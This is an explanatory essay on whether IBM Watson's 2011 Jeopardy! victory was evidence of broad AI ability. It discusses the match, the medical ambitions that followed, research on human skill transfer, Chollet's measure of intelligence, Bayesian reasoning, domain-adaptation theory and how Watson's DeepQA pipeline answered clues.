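# Does winning at games such as Jeopardy! show that an AI is broadly capable?

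## What Watson's quiz win was taken to show

Watson was a computer system that IBM built to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show. In a match broadcast in February 2011, it beat the show's two most famous champions. The day after the last broadcast, IBM announced that it would take the technology into medicine, and many people expected the quiz win to lead to success there. Whether they had good reason to is part of a wider question in artificial intelligence, which is how much a system's success at one task reveals about its other abilities. This matters to anyone who has to judge a system by a test score, because people use the system for far more than the test covered. Researchers speak of transfer when skill or knowledge gained on one task improves performance on another.

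### The match and its rules

The match took place in January 2011 at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, and aired on three evenings in February. Watson's opponents were Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won the most prize money on the show. John Markoff (2011) reports in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* that Watson and Rutter were tied at $5,000 after the first evening. By the end of the second, Watson had $35,734 to Rutter's $10,400 and Jennings's $4,800. The final totals were $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

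A game of *Jeopardy!* has two rounds of 30 clues each, in six categories of five. The host reads each clue aloud, and the first player to buzz in after the host finishes may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the other players try. Three clues in each game are "Daily Doubles", which only the player who picked them may answer, for a stake that player chooses. At the end, all three players bet on a last clue, "Final Jeopardy", and write down their answers. The 2011 match combined the scores from two games.

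IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out two kinds of clue, and *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) gives examples of both. Audiovisual clues depend on a picture, sound or film clip, such as a photograph of a bomber that contestants must identify as a B-52. Watson could not see or hear, and the show already drops these clues for contestants with impaired sight or hearing. The other kind needs spoken instructions from the host. In one category, the host explains that each clue is a word made of two postal abbreviations, so "Vain" stands for Virginia and Indiana. Leaving out this second kind matters more for judging how general Watson was, because these clues test whether a player can take in a new rule and apply it at once.

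The buzzer caused the most argument. David Gondek explained in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* (2010) that Watson received each clue as text as soon as it appeared on the board. When the host stopped reading, an operator switched on a light for the human players, and Watson got an electronic signal at the same instant. The Associated Press (2011) reported that IBM had to add a mechanical thumb because the show wanted the machine to press a real button, as people do. A player who presses too early loses about a quarter of a second, so the best humans time their press to the host's last word. Gondek noted that they could beat Watson this way because it could only react to the signal.

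The human players did not often beat Watson to the buzzer. Markoff reported that Watson, when highly confident, could press within 10 milliseconds, and that it buzzed first on 24 of the 30 clues in the second round. IBM researchers Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Analysis of Watson’s Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* that when Watson and two elite players all tried to buzz, Watson got in first about 70 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were equally quick. Jennings wrote, in an article excerpted in Newsday's *Ken Jennings on Watson, IBM*, that the computer "couldn't be beaten on speed".

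Speed mattered so much because the humans usually knew the answers too. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that the ten best players on record try to buzz on 85.5 percent of clues and are right on 91.5 percent of those they answer. At those rates, two such players would both have the right answer ready on at least six clues in ten, and the faster one to buzz would win the money. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) thought that Watson would still have done very well without the buzzer, but in a much closer match, and he suggested delaying its buzz by a tenth of a second. Time's television columnist went further, writing that Watson had "essentially won a speed contest". That understates what Watson did, because it could not buzz until it had found an answer and estimated how likely it was to be right, which usually took about three seconds.

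Watson's betting and choice of clues also helped it win. Tesauro and colleagues found that in simulated games Watson won 50 percent of the time when it made these decisions with simple rules of thumb, and 70 percent with the strategies IBM had developed. The margin on television is therefore a poor measure of how much better Watson was at answering questions, and Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that one or two games would be too few to measure that. Better evidence comes from 55 practice games against former champions in the autumn of 2010, of which Watson won 39. Watson had the same advantage on the buzzer in those games, but they leave little doubt that it played *Jeopardy!* as a whole at champion level.

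### From the quiz to the clinic

IBM had wanted more than a quiz player from the start. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that better question answering could help professionals make decisions in fields including health care, business intelligence, security and customer support. The game they had picked covered so many subjects that a program prepared for only a few would have lost. In a sample of 20,000 clues, they counted 2,500 different words for the type of thing the answer should be, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample.

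On 17 February IBM (2011) announced a research agreement with Nuance, a maker of speech-recognition software, to apply Watson's methods to diagnosing and treating patients. The companies expected to have products on sale in 18 to 24 months. Doctors at Columbia University would look for problems in medical practice that the technology might help with, and colleagues at the University of Maryland would work out how it should interact with medical staff. In another release in March, IBM (2011) quoted the chancellor of the University of Pittsburgh, who saw "far-reaching implications" for education, business, law and medicine.

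The press accepted the idea with little criticism. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* repeated IBM's description of a doctor who asks the machine a question aloud and gets an answer drawn from textbooks, earlier cases and the latest journals, perhaps with a confidence score. Markoff wrote that Watson had shown "its facility with medical diagnosis" during the match. His evidence was that Watson had answered "narcolepsy" to one clue about a sleep disorder that can make people nod off while standing up. Watson had to find the word that fit a definition, whereas a doctor with a tired patient starts without a definition and has to rule out a dozen more common explanations.

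### Reactions for and against

Richard Doherty, a computer-industry analyst, told eSchool News that Watson was the most significant breakthrough of the century. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil saw it as a sign that computers were moving into a form of thought that had set humans apart. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher broadly sympathetic to such hopes, quoted Kurzweil in *Watson*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, but disagreed. He argued that Watson matched the text of a question against large amounts of possible answer text, and that general intelligence would require much more.

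A post in The New Atlantis (2011), a journal of technology and society, called the win a giant leap "for robot publicity, but only a small step for robotkind". It argued that most clues contain keywords that would lead a search engine straight to the answer, and listed Watson's mistakes as evidence. One clue asked for a gymnast's anatomical oddity. The correct answer was a missing leg, but Watson said "leg". Another clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", asked for the city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both humans wrote Chicago, but Watson wrote Toronto.

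Readers of the post objected, and they were right on some points. One argued that a search engine returns pages containing the answer, while Watson had to commit to a single answer and usually had low confidence when it lacked a good one. The Toronto blunder supports this, since Watson put five question marks after the answer to show very low confidence and had bet only $947 on it. Ferrucci told Markoff that answers in a category with a title like "U.S. Cities" are often not American cities, so the system had learned not to rely on the title, a sensible habit on *Jeopardy!* but of doubtful use elsewhere.

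Aaronson was impressed by Watson, but he reported a different doubt among his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IBM described Watson as a general question-answering system that happened to play *Jeopardy!*. These colleagues suspected that IBM had designed it for the show from the beginning and hoped to find other uses later.

That suspicion is about whether Watson was a narrow system, meaning one built for a single task or a small family of tasks. Users of the discussion forum LessWrong debated this in a thread called *Who says Watson is only a narrow AI*. The first poster wrote that Watson could cover a short but steadily growing list of human occupations, and asked in effect how long the list must get before "narrow" no longer fits. One commenter replied that Watson could not plan its way through an unfamiliar problem, or even play the board game Parcheesi, unless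 a person wrote new code for it. The same commenter thought Watson much less narrow than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because extracting knowledge from ordinary English has so many uses. Another was hopeful about medicine, because older medical programs had needed an expert to feed them information in the right form, and a machine that could read might do that job itself.

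In *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on the prospects and dangers of advanced AI, KatjaGrace (2014) asked which demonstrations of AI had most changed people's expectations. A participant called mvp9 named Watson, for its handling of indirect questions, but added that its workings seemed as "brittle and narrow as Deep Blue". SteveG replied that the win was evidence of what engineers could do. Given enough time, a good team could now probably build a specialised system to beat the best human expert at a much wider range of tasks than people had thought, and it was no longer clear which narrow project would be beyond such a team. A third participant, NxGenSentience, thought the win meant almost nothing, because a large team with a large budget can always handcraft a program for one purpose.

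SteveG and NxGenSentience both thought that Watson was a specialised product of money and skilled labour. One took this as a reason to expect many more such products, while the other took it as a reason to be unimpressed.

### The sceptical argument

The last step in the argument against reading much into Watson's win concerns dominance. Dominance here means outperforming people on most tasks that matter, or being able to beat them in open competition.

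1. The match showed that Watson was skilled at one task: answering short written clues, each with a single accepted answer, under the rules of *Jeopardy!*.
2. Processing language and practising medicine differ in what they demand.
3. Success at one task is strong evidence about another only if the two demand much the same things.
4. So the win is weak evidence that Watson would be good at medicine.
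5. Dominance would take success at a great many tasks, most of them even less like a quiz than medicine is. So the win is weaker evidence still of dominance.

The first premise had support from Eric Nyberg of Carnegie Mellon University, who had worked on Watson since 2007. He told eSchool News that Watson "does just one task: answer questions". An opponent can fairly reply that this is an unusually large task, given the 2,500 kinds of answer that Ferrucci and colleagues counted.

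The best source for the second premise is Eliot Siegel, a Maryland radiologist who was about to work with IBM and expected tools like Watson to be an accepted part of medicine within ten years. He told eSchool News that a quiz clue has one correct answer, whereas a patient may have several possible diagnoses at once, and that the information about a patient is sometimes false or contradictory. Watson could also skip most clues when its confidence was low, though not Daily Doubles or Final Jeopardy, while a doctor often has to make a decision despite being unsure. But Herbert Chase, a professor of medicine at Columbia, told Markoff that medical teaching was still very much based on memory, and a machine that recalls facts and accurately estimates its confidence in them has part of what a doctor needs. How damaging the second premise is depends on how large that part is.

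The third premise matters most, and it conflicts with people's useful habit of inferring one another's general ability from a particular success. Someone who wins at *Jeopardy!* can almost certainly learn Parcheesi in ten minutes, follow a new instruction and notice that Toronto is in Canada. A LessWrong post, *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers of earlier decades would have thought winning the quiz required general intelligence, and that Watson proved them wrong by winning without it. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who had not expected machines to manage *Jeopardy!* so soon, argued in The Wall Street Journal's *Natural Intelligence Still Has Its Advantages* (2018) that AI systems solve problems very differently from people, often by picking up a statistical pattern, and that their performance can collapse when something about the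 data changes. A machine that matches a person's score by a different method may therefore lack the other abilities that person has.

The argument concludes that the win is weak evidence about medicine, but it is still evidence. Someone who thought in 2010 that no computer could cope with loosely worded English had good reason to reconsider. The final step is open to a different objection, because the definition of dominance has two halves. SteveG remarked in the reading group that a system may be quite deficient in some respects, compared with people, and still be extremely dangerous. The second half, prevailing over people in a contest, may take only a few strong abilities of the right kind, so a lack of breadth counts for less against it than against the first half.

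### Three meanings of "carries over"

People who argued about Watson often meant different things by the claim that its ability would carry over to medicine.

They might have meant that the trained system would transfer, with the same program doing well on the new task unchanged. Testing that would mean giving the machine that won the quiz a set of medical problems and counting its right answers. The match could not show how it would do, and IBM did not promise that it would do well. Siegel expected that his hospital would not use Watson on patients for at least two years, because the team would need that time to teach the program to read electronic medical records, supply it with medical literature and check its analyses.

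In 2011 IBM announced transfer of the method, in which the same design or learning procedure succeeds on a new task after engineers have rebuilt or retrained it. The relevant evidence is a record of attempts, including the failed ones, and of how much adaptation each took in new data, components and training. The record has to include the adaptation because, with enough of it, engineers can make almost any design do almost anything, and the credit then belongs to them. SteveG's remark about teams is the loosest form of this claim. IBM later took Watson into cancer hospitals, which tested the method in practice.

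If two skills are correlated across AI systems, systems that do well on one task tend to do well on the other, whether or not either skill causes the other. Both scores might rise together because the developers with the most computing power and the best data build systems that are better at everything. Such a correlation is useful for prediction even if practice at one task does not improve performance on the other. Testing for it requires scores from many systems on both tasks, so Watson's win, a single system's result on one task, could not show whether the correlation existed.

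To show that training on one task affects performance on another, researchers need to train one copy of a system on the first task, leave another copy without that training, and compare the two on the second task. It also matters a great deal how similar the tasks are. Near transfer is transfer to a similar task, as from *Jeopardy!* to another trivia quiz, and far transfer is transfer to a task that has little in common with the first, such as planning a patient's treatment. How similar two tasks look is a poor guide to how similar they are. A quiz clue about narcolepsy and a doctor's note about a sleepy patient are both short English texts on the same subject, but they call for quite different work.

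These questions were natural in 2011, when they concerned a machine that IBM had built for one show. The strongest systems of 2026 are general models, mostly language models, and people use a single trained model for many tasks in many fields. Such a model often doesn't need to be rebuilt for a new field, so people can test directly whether the trained system carries over, which was largely a matter of conjecture with Watson.

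## When one success is evidence of other abilities

Without a direct test, people could only infer Watson's other abilities from one impressive performance, as they do with one another. That inference is often right for people, and psychologists have studied why for more than a century.

### Why the inference works for people

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even on tests that seem unrelated. He proposed that a single general ability contributes to performance on all of them. Psychologists now use the term "general factor" for a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Researchers have since looked for such a factor in AI models too.

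*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reported that chess players score half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, which puts the average player ahead of about 69 percent of non-players. Stronger players also tend to have better memories, work faster and reason better about new problems than weaker ones. Learning that a new colleague is a strong chess player is therefore some reason to expect them to think quickly about other things.

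One possible explanation is that chess trains the mind, and several countries have put it in the school curriculum. But experiments with other skills had given reason to doubt this long before. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise marking every printed word that contained both an e and an s until they were much faster, and tested them on marking words before and after. By "function" they meant almost any mental skill, including spelling, chess and reasoning. In the first of their articles, which reports on only six people, they concluded that improving one function need not improve similar ones, and may even harm them. Practice at one task helped with another only where the two had identical elements.

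*Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies of chess lessons and found an average gain of 0.34 standard deviations, with 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. A gain of 0.34 would lift a child from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. But in nearly all the studies, the control group just carried on with school as usual. Any new activity with a keen instructor might raise scores for a while, so a fair test needs an active control group, which spends the same time on something else that is new and absorbing. Only one of the 24 studies had such a group, and it found a gain of 0.10.

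There is more evidence on music lessons and on exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. The table gives the gains Sala and Gobet report, in standard deviations.

| Training | Skills tested | Gain over passive controls | Gain over active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | School subjects and cognitive tests | 0.34 (all 24 studies, nearly all passive) | 0.10 (one study) |
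| Music | School subjects and cognitive tests | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | School subjects and cognitive tests | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory | Other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Practicing memory tasks clearly improves performance on other memory tasks, which is called near transfer. Far transfer, meaning improvement on different kinds of tasks, almost disappears when the control group is also given something interesting to do.

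Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, applied stricter standards to the chess studies. They dropped 18 of the 24, mostly because the studies relied on questionnaires, let children choose whether to take part or did not test them beforehand. After adding three others, they found an average gain of 0.13. In the three studies with active controls, the average gain was 0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.25, so a small benefit is still possible.

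Two direct trials of chess lessons also found no academic benefit. Sala and Gobet's *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017) describes an experiment with 233 Italian schoolchildren. One group had 25 hours of chess lessons, another had 25 hours of checkers, and the rest had only their normal classes. On a six-question mathematics test afterwards, the adjusted averages were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for checkers and 1.83 for normal classes, differences small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had not assigned the classes at random, which weakens the result. The paper also describes a British trial that did use random assignment, with nearly 2,000 children in each group. A year after the lessons ended, the chess players did no better than the others in public examinations in mathematics, science or literacy, even though the control group had been given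 no alternative activity.

Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, discuss a 2019 article in which 48 researchers argue that it is too early to generalise about all kinds of training, because each kind will have its own pattern of effects. Gobet and Sala reply that they looked for such differences in far transfer and found no more than chance would produce. Sala and colleagues call the lack of generalisation "an invariant of human cognition". That is a strong conclusion to draw from mostly short courses, since years of study might have effects that 25 hours of lessons do not.

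Still, the chess results show that two abilities can go together even if practising one does little or nothing for the other. Sala and Gobet think that people with greater cognitive ability are more likely to take up chess and to become good at it. If so, a chess title is evidence of that ability even if playing chess did not improve it. The same may be true of executive functions, the mental skills people use to direct their behaviour towards a goal. The systematic review *School-based language, math, and reading interventions for executive functions* notes that these skills correlate with success at school but that training them seems to do little for schoolwork.

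François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares this with physical fitness. If researchers tested many people at sprinting, swimming and sit-ups, the scores would all correlate, partly because things like lung capacity help with all three. That correlation is a fact about human bodies, so a motorcycle's ability to beat every sprinter over 100 metres is not evidence that it can swim.

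### Judging machines as if they were people

People estimate someone's competence over a whole area from one performance, and they are usually about right. A traveller who gets confident, sensible directions from a stranger will go on to ask how to pay on the bus. A shopper who asks for an electrical fitting and is sent to the garden tools will find a different employee next time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) argued that people wrongly apply the same habit to machines.

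Brooks then imagined a person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park. Anyone would assume that this person also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw it, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same description, but it could only label images. The example is now dated, because a general model of 2026 can both describe the photograph and answer Brooks's questions.

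Brooks similarly wrote that a good human player can cope with a small change in a game's rules, while Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not. More than 100 scientists had supported AlphaGo. For each new problem, he wrote, people had to prepare training data, write special code and design a suitable learning structure. People who see only the match don't see this work.

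Brooks was concerned with what a particular system can do, whereas Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) criticises a belief about progress in the whole field. People often call a narrow success a first step towards general intelligence, as though the two lay on one continuum. IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and others had described Deep Blue and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in similar terms. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert thought common sense was the obstacle that people kept failing to foresee.

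The monkey comparison works because no amount of better climbing will get anyone to the moon. It fits an AI system only if the system's method has a similar limit, which is often hard to know in advance. It fits Deep Blue well because, according to Chollet, neither the program nor what its builders had learned was useful for anything except similar board games. It doesn't fit GPT-3 well. Larger language models of the same broad type became the general models that people now use for all sorts of work, so it was reasonable to call GPT-3 a step. But GPT-3 could already do many different language tasks when it came out, so people who expected more from it were relying on more than one success.

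Mitchell also thinks that the words people use for machines encourage the mistake. An IBM executive said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and a listener will naturally assume that it understood them as a doctor would. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems that researchers use to score AI systems, can also have misleading names. When a machine beat the human score on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a headline said that AI was now better than people at question answering. But the benchmark tests a very limited form of that skill, and a program can sometimes score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

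### How far a win should change an estimate

Both arguments depend on how easily a machine could have won without the broader ability. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies this with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a win for a contestant with broad ability divided by the chance for one without it. The odds of broad ability after a win are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

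As an invented example, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people have broad ability, so a person picked at random has a 10 percent chance of having it. Half of those 100 people would win a certain difficult quiz, and so would 1 percent of the other 900. That makes 50 winners with broad ability and 9 without it. A person with broad ability is 50 times as likely to win, and a win raises the probability that someone has broad ability from 10 percent to 50 out of 59, or about 85 percent.

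Now suppose engineers have built 1,000 machines especially for this quiz, and 100 of them have broad ability. Half of those 100 win, as before, but so do a quarter of the other 900, because their builders prepared them for the quiz. That makes 50 winners with broad ability and 225 without it. A machine with broad ability is only twice as likely to win as one without it, so a win raises the probability that a machine has broad ability from 10 percent to about 18 percent (50 out of 275).

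The quiz is as hard for machines as for people, and contestants with broad ability win as often in either group. A machine's win is weaker evidence of broad ability only because special preparation gave machines without it a good chance of winning. The conclusion also depends on the starting probability, and few people in 2011 would have given a machine a 10 percent chance of broad ability. If the starting probability is 1 percent, a win that is 50 times as likely with broad ability as without it raises the probability to about 34 percent. A win that is only twice as likely raises it to about 2 percent.

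Nobody knows the true ratio for Watson. IBM chose the game first, analysed thousands of its clues and worked out betting strategies for it, and each of these steps makes a win more likely for a machine without broad ability. The ratio also depends on which other ability is being considered. A machine that was very bad at ordinary trivia would almost never win at *Jeopardy!*, so the win is strong evidence that Watson could have played other trivia quizzes.

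### Tasks that look alike

A theorem from machine learning shows what must be true, besides two tasks being similar, for success on one to be evidence of success on the other. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) considers programs that sort inputs into two classes, as a spam filter does. Such a program learns a rule on one task, the source, and applies it unchanged to another, the target. In the terms used for Watson, this is transfer of the trained system.

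Each task has a distribution of inputs, which is how often each kind of message turns up, and a right answer for each input. For any rule that the program could learn, Ben-David and colleagues proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

- The source error and target error are the shares of inputs that the rule gets wrong on each task.
- The divergence depends only on the inputs and ignores the right answers. Any two rules that the program could learn will disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two shares that any pair of rules can produce.
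- λ (lambda) depends on the right answers. Of all the rules that the program could learn, one has the lowest total error over the two tasks. λ is that total, meaning the rule's source error plus its target error.

The proof compares the learned rule with the rule that has the lowest total error, called the joint rule here. On the target task, the learned rule can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target inputs exceeds their rate on the source inputs by at most half the divergence. On the source inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding the joint rule's target error, the two source errors and half the divergence gives the bound. Estimating the divergence from samples adds a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

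Suppose a spam filter learned from the mail of everyone in an office and gets 4 percent of it wrong. A new employee receives a different mix of mail, and half the divergence between the two mixes is 6 percent. The best joint rule would get 1 percent of the office's mail wrong and 2 percent of the new employee's, so λ is 3 percent. The filter will then get at most 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 percent of the new employee's mail wrong.

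Suppose instead that the newcomer gets the same mix of mail as everyone else but likes newsletters, which make up 30 percent of the mail and which the rest of the office counts as spam. The divergence is zero, because nobody could tell the two tasks apart by looking at the messages. But however a rule classifies a newsletter, it is wrong for either the office or the newcomer. Every rule therefore has a total error of at least 30 percent for the two tasks, so λ is at least 30 percent and the bound rises to at least 34 percent. In this case the filter does perform badly. It is wrong about only 4 percent of the mail by the office's standards, so it must be wrong about at least 26 percent by the newcomer's.

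The clue about narcolepsy and the note about a sleepy patient differ in the same way, since similar words call for different responses.

The divergence is fairly easy to estimate because it requires no right answers. Researchers can train a program to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the worse it does, the smaller the divergence. Estimating λ, however, requires right answers from the target task. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases that interest them, but they say that if it is large, training on the source alone will not produce a good rule for the target. Someone who wants to know whether a system's skill will carry over therefore needs some right answers for the new task, and once they have them, it is simpler to test the system on them.

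General models complicate this because their input includes users' instructions. In the office example, someone could add the recipient's name to every message. One rule could then suit everybody, and λ would be close to zero. But the name would also make the newcomer's mail easy to tell from the rest. If the program can learn rules that use the name, the divergence can grow so large that the bound allows any error up to 100 percent. The theorem then doesn't help predict whether transfer will happen.

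### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet, who worked at Google when he wrote his paper, thinks researchers should measure more than a system's performance to judge its intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which he distinguishes from its skill at a given task. By this definition, an intelligent system becomes highly skilled at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks with little built-in knowledge and little experience.

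In people, skill is a good sign of efficient learning. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it within part of one lifetime, using abilities that could also have been used to learn many other things. Developers can give a machine skill without such efficiency by building in their own knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet gives the extreme example of a program that stores a huge number of situations, each with a good action. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, the program could play any video game well, but it would have learned nothing useful elsewhere.

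OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, is his main recent case. OpenAI trained it on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

This also helps to answer the complaint that AI's critics raise their standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, such as play good checkers, critics would reply that it was not thinking. Bailey, in *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, replies that people had assumed only a broadly intelligent machine could win at chess, because humans use many abilities to play it, and that this assumption turned out to be false.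 Allen Newell, a founder of AI, had listed some of those abilities in 1973, including planning, evaluation and learning from books. Chollet agrees that people use them in chess, and attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the engineers who wrote it.

The reply is fair, but critics who rely on it ought to say beforehand what would convince them. Chollet did this with a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge that all people share, and to be easy for people but hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet makes much the same objection to chess, and a developer who knows what ARC puzzles are like can prepare for them.

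How a system got its skill doesn't always matter to the people who use it. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when that task is exactly what they want done. A hospital that needs a program to read one kind of scan has no reason to object if the developer achieved that skill by training the program on a million examples. Problems arise when a scan shows something that wasn't in those examples and that the developer hasn't seen either.

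### Why games suit machines

Skill at games is unusually easy to develop in an AI. The rules are fixed, so developers know which moves are possible and that these won't change, whereas medicine changes with every new drug. Games also have clear scores, so a developer or a learning program can measure at once whether a change improved play. A doctor may wait years to find out whether a treatment worked, and may never know what would have happened without it.

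A game's score also covers everything that matters in the game. Chollet points out that engineers and learning programs will take any shortcut that raises the score. This is harmless if winning is the only aim, but on other tasks the shortcuts can damage whatever the score leaves out.

Games are also easy to repeat. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned its board games by playing against itself millions of times. Nobody can treat the same patient a million times to see which treatment works best.

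*Jeopardy!* offers fewer of these advantages than chess does. People write the clues in ordinary, often playful English, and a computer cannot produce more of them by playing against itself. However, IBM's team had a large stock of old clues with known answers and could simulate the betting.

### Whether success at many tasks would be enough

Someone who draws broad conclusions from AI's successes can reply that these objections apply only to a single task. Engineers can build a machine for chess or for a quiz, but each additional task takes more work. If the tasks are varied enough, building a special solution for each one becomes hopeless, and only a system with broad ability could master them all.

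The invented numbers from the quiz example support this up to a point. The probability that the machine has broad ability again starts at 10 percent, and each win is twice as likely if it does. If the machine wins at five tasks and only broad ability connects the wins, the ratios multiply to 32 and the probability rises to about 78 percent. But the wins may also be connected because one skilled and wealthy team prepared the machine for all five tasks. If any team that could manage one of the tasks was certain to manage the rest, the four extra wins add nothing, and the probability stays at the 18 percent reached after the first win.

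In 2019 Chollet thought the second case was closer to the truth. Researchers had begun to test systems on collections of tasks, such as a set of Atari video games and the language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE. Developers knew all the tasks in advance and could train for them, so in his view these collections still measured skill at those tasks. Mitchell reported in 2021 that the best machines had passed the human score on GLUE and on two reading benchmarks but were still far from matching people's general ability with language. This counts against the claim that success on any collection of tasks shows broad ability. It is weaker evidence against the claim about varied tasks, because every task in GLUE tests written English.

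Intelligence tests for people avoid the problem by using questions that the test-takers have not practised. This method fails with machines if the developers have seen the questions. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet says that Evans had solved the puzzles himself and written his solution as a program.

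Testers can guard against special engineering by choosing the tasks after the developers have finished the system. Chollet mentions two competitions, the Animal-AI Olympics and a contest in general video-game playing, that tested programs on tasks or games they had not seen. He also warns that a new level of a familiar game is only a new example of a known task. General models are harder to test this way, because their training data includes so much text that a task new to the testers may still have a close match in it. But if testers can rule that out, and a finished system does well on many different kinds of tasks that its developers did not foresee, special engineering is no longer a plausible explanation and the reply is correct for such tests.

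The match did not test Watson on a new task. The clues were new to Watson and covered a huge range of subjects, but IBM had spent several years preparing it to answer Jeopardy! clues. Clues in which the host explains a new rule would have been closer to a new task, but the match did not include them.

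## Tests of Watson on other kinds of questions

IBM's researchers tested Watson on questions they had not designed it for, taken from an older research competition, a quiz for trainee doctors and practice material for medical exams. How well Watson did depended on which parts of the program suited any factual question and which suited only *Jeopardy!*.

### How Watson answered a clue

Watson ran on a design IBM called DeepQA. It gathered many possible answers to a clue, looked for evidence for each, and chose between them only at the end. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Nixon.

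Before any game, the team had stored a large collection of text, including encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. Software had enlarged it by finding related web pages and keeping the most informative passages. Watson could not use the web during play, so it had to find everything in this collection. Given a clue, it went through these steps:

1. It analysed the clue's grammar and looked for the word that stood for the answer, which here is "He". It also looked for relations between the things in the clue and for any word that gave the answer's type, such as "city".
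2. It ran several kinds of search on its collection and took possible answers from the results, such as the titles of articles and the names in passages. This produced several hundred candidates. For about 85 percent of clues, the right answer was somewhere in the top 250. If the search missed it, the later steps could not bring it back.
3. Quick checks, such as how likely each candidate was to be of the right type, picked out about 100 candidates for closer study.
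4. Watson searched again for each of these, this time adding the candidate to the search terms from the clue. One passage it found for Nixon was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."
5. More than 50 scoring programs rated how well the evidence supported each candidate.
6. Watson merged candidates that were different names for the same thing, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe, and combined their scores.
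7. A statistical model turned each candidate's scores into a confidence, which is an estimate of the chance that it was right. IBM had trained this model on old clues with known answers. Watson used the confidence of its best candidate, along with the state of the game, to decide whether to buzz.

Much of Watson's skill lay in how it scored possible answers. One scorer counted the words a passage shared with the clue, giving more weight to rare words. Another looked for the longest similar stretches of text. On the passage about the pardon, these two gave Ford almost the same score as Nixon. A third compared the grammar and matched the person pardoned in the clue to Nixon in the passage. This clue therefore needed more than the keywords that The New Atlantis had described as enough for most clues.

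Other scorers checked dates, places and types. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two most likely candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and a date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Types were harder to check. In a set of slides, Ferrucci and colleagues use a clue that asks for the liquid around a cell's nucleus. The right answer, cytoplasm, at first scored only 0.2 as a kind of liquid, while plasma scored 0.7. But Watson found a passage describing cytoplasm as a fluid, and it had learned from a lot of text that fluids can be liquids, so it raised cytoplasm's score.

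Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2 percent of Jeopardy! clues and relied on ordinary text for the rest. So in principle, a team could replace its encyclopedias with medical textbooks and ask it about diseases.

### The parts made for *Jeopardy!*

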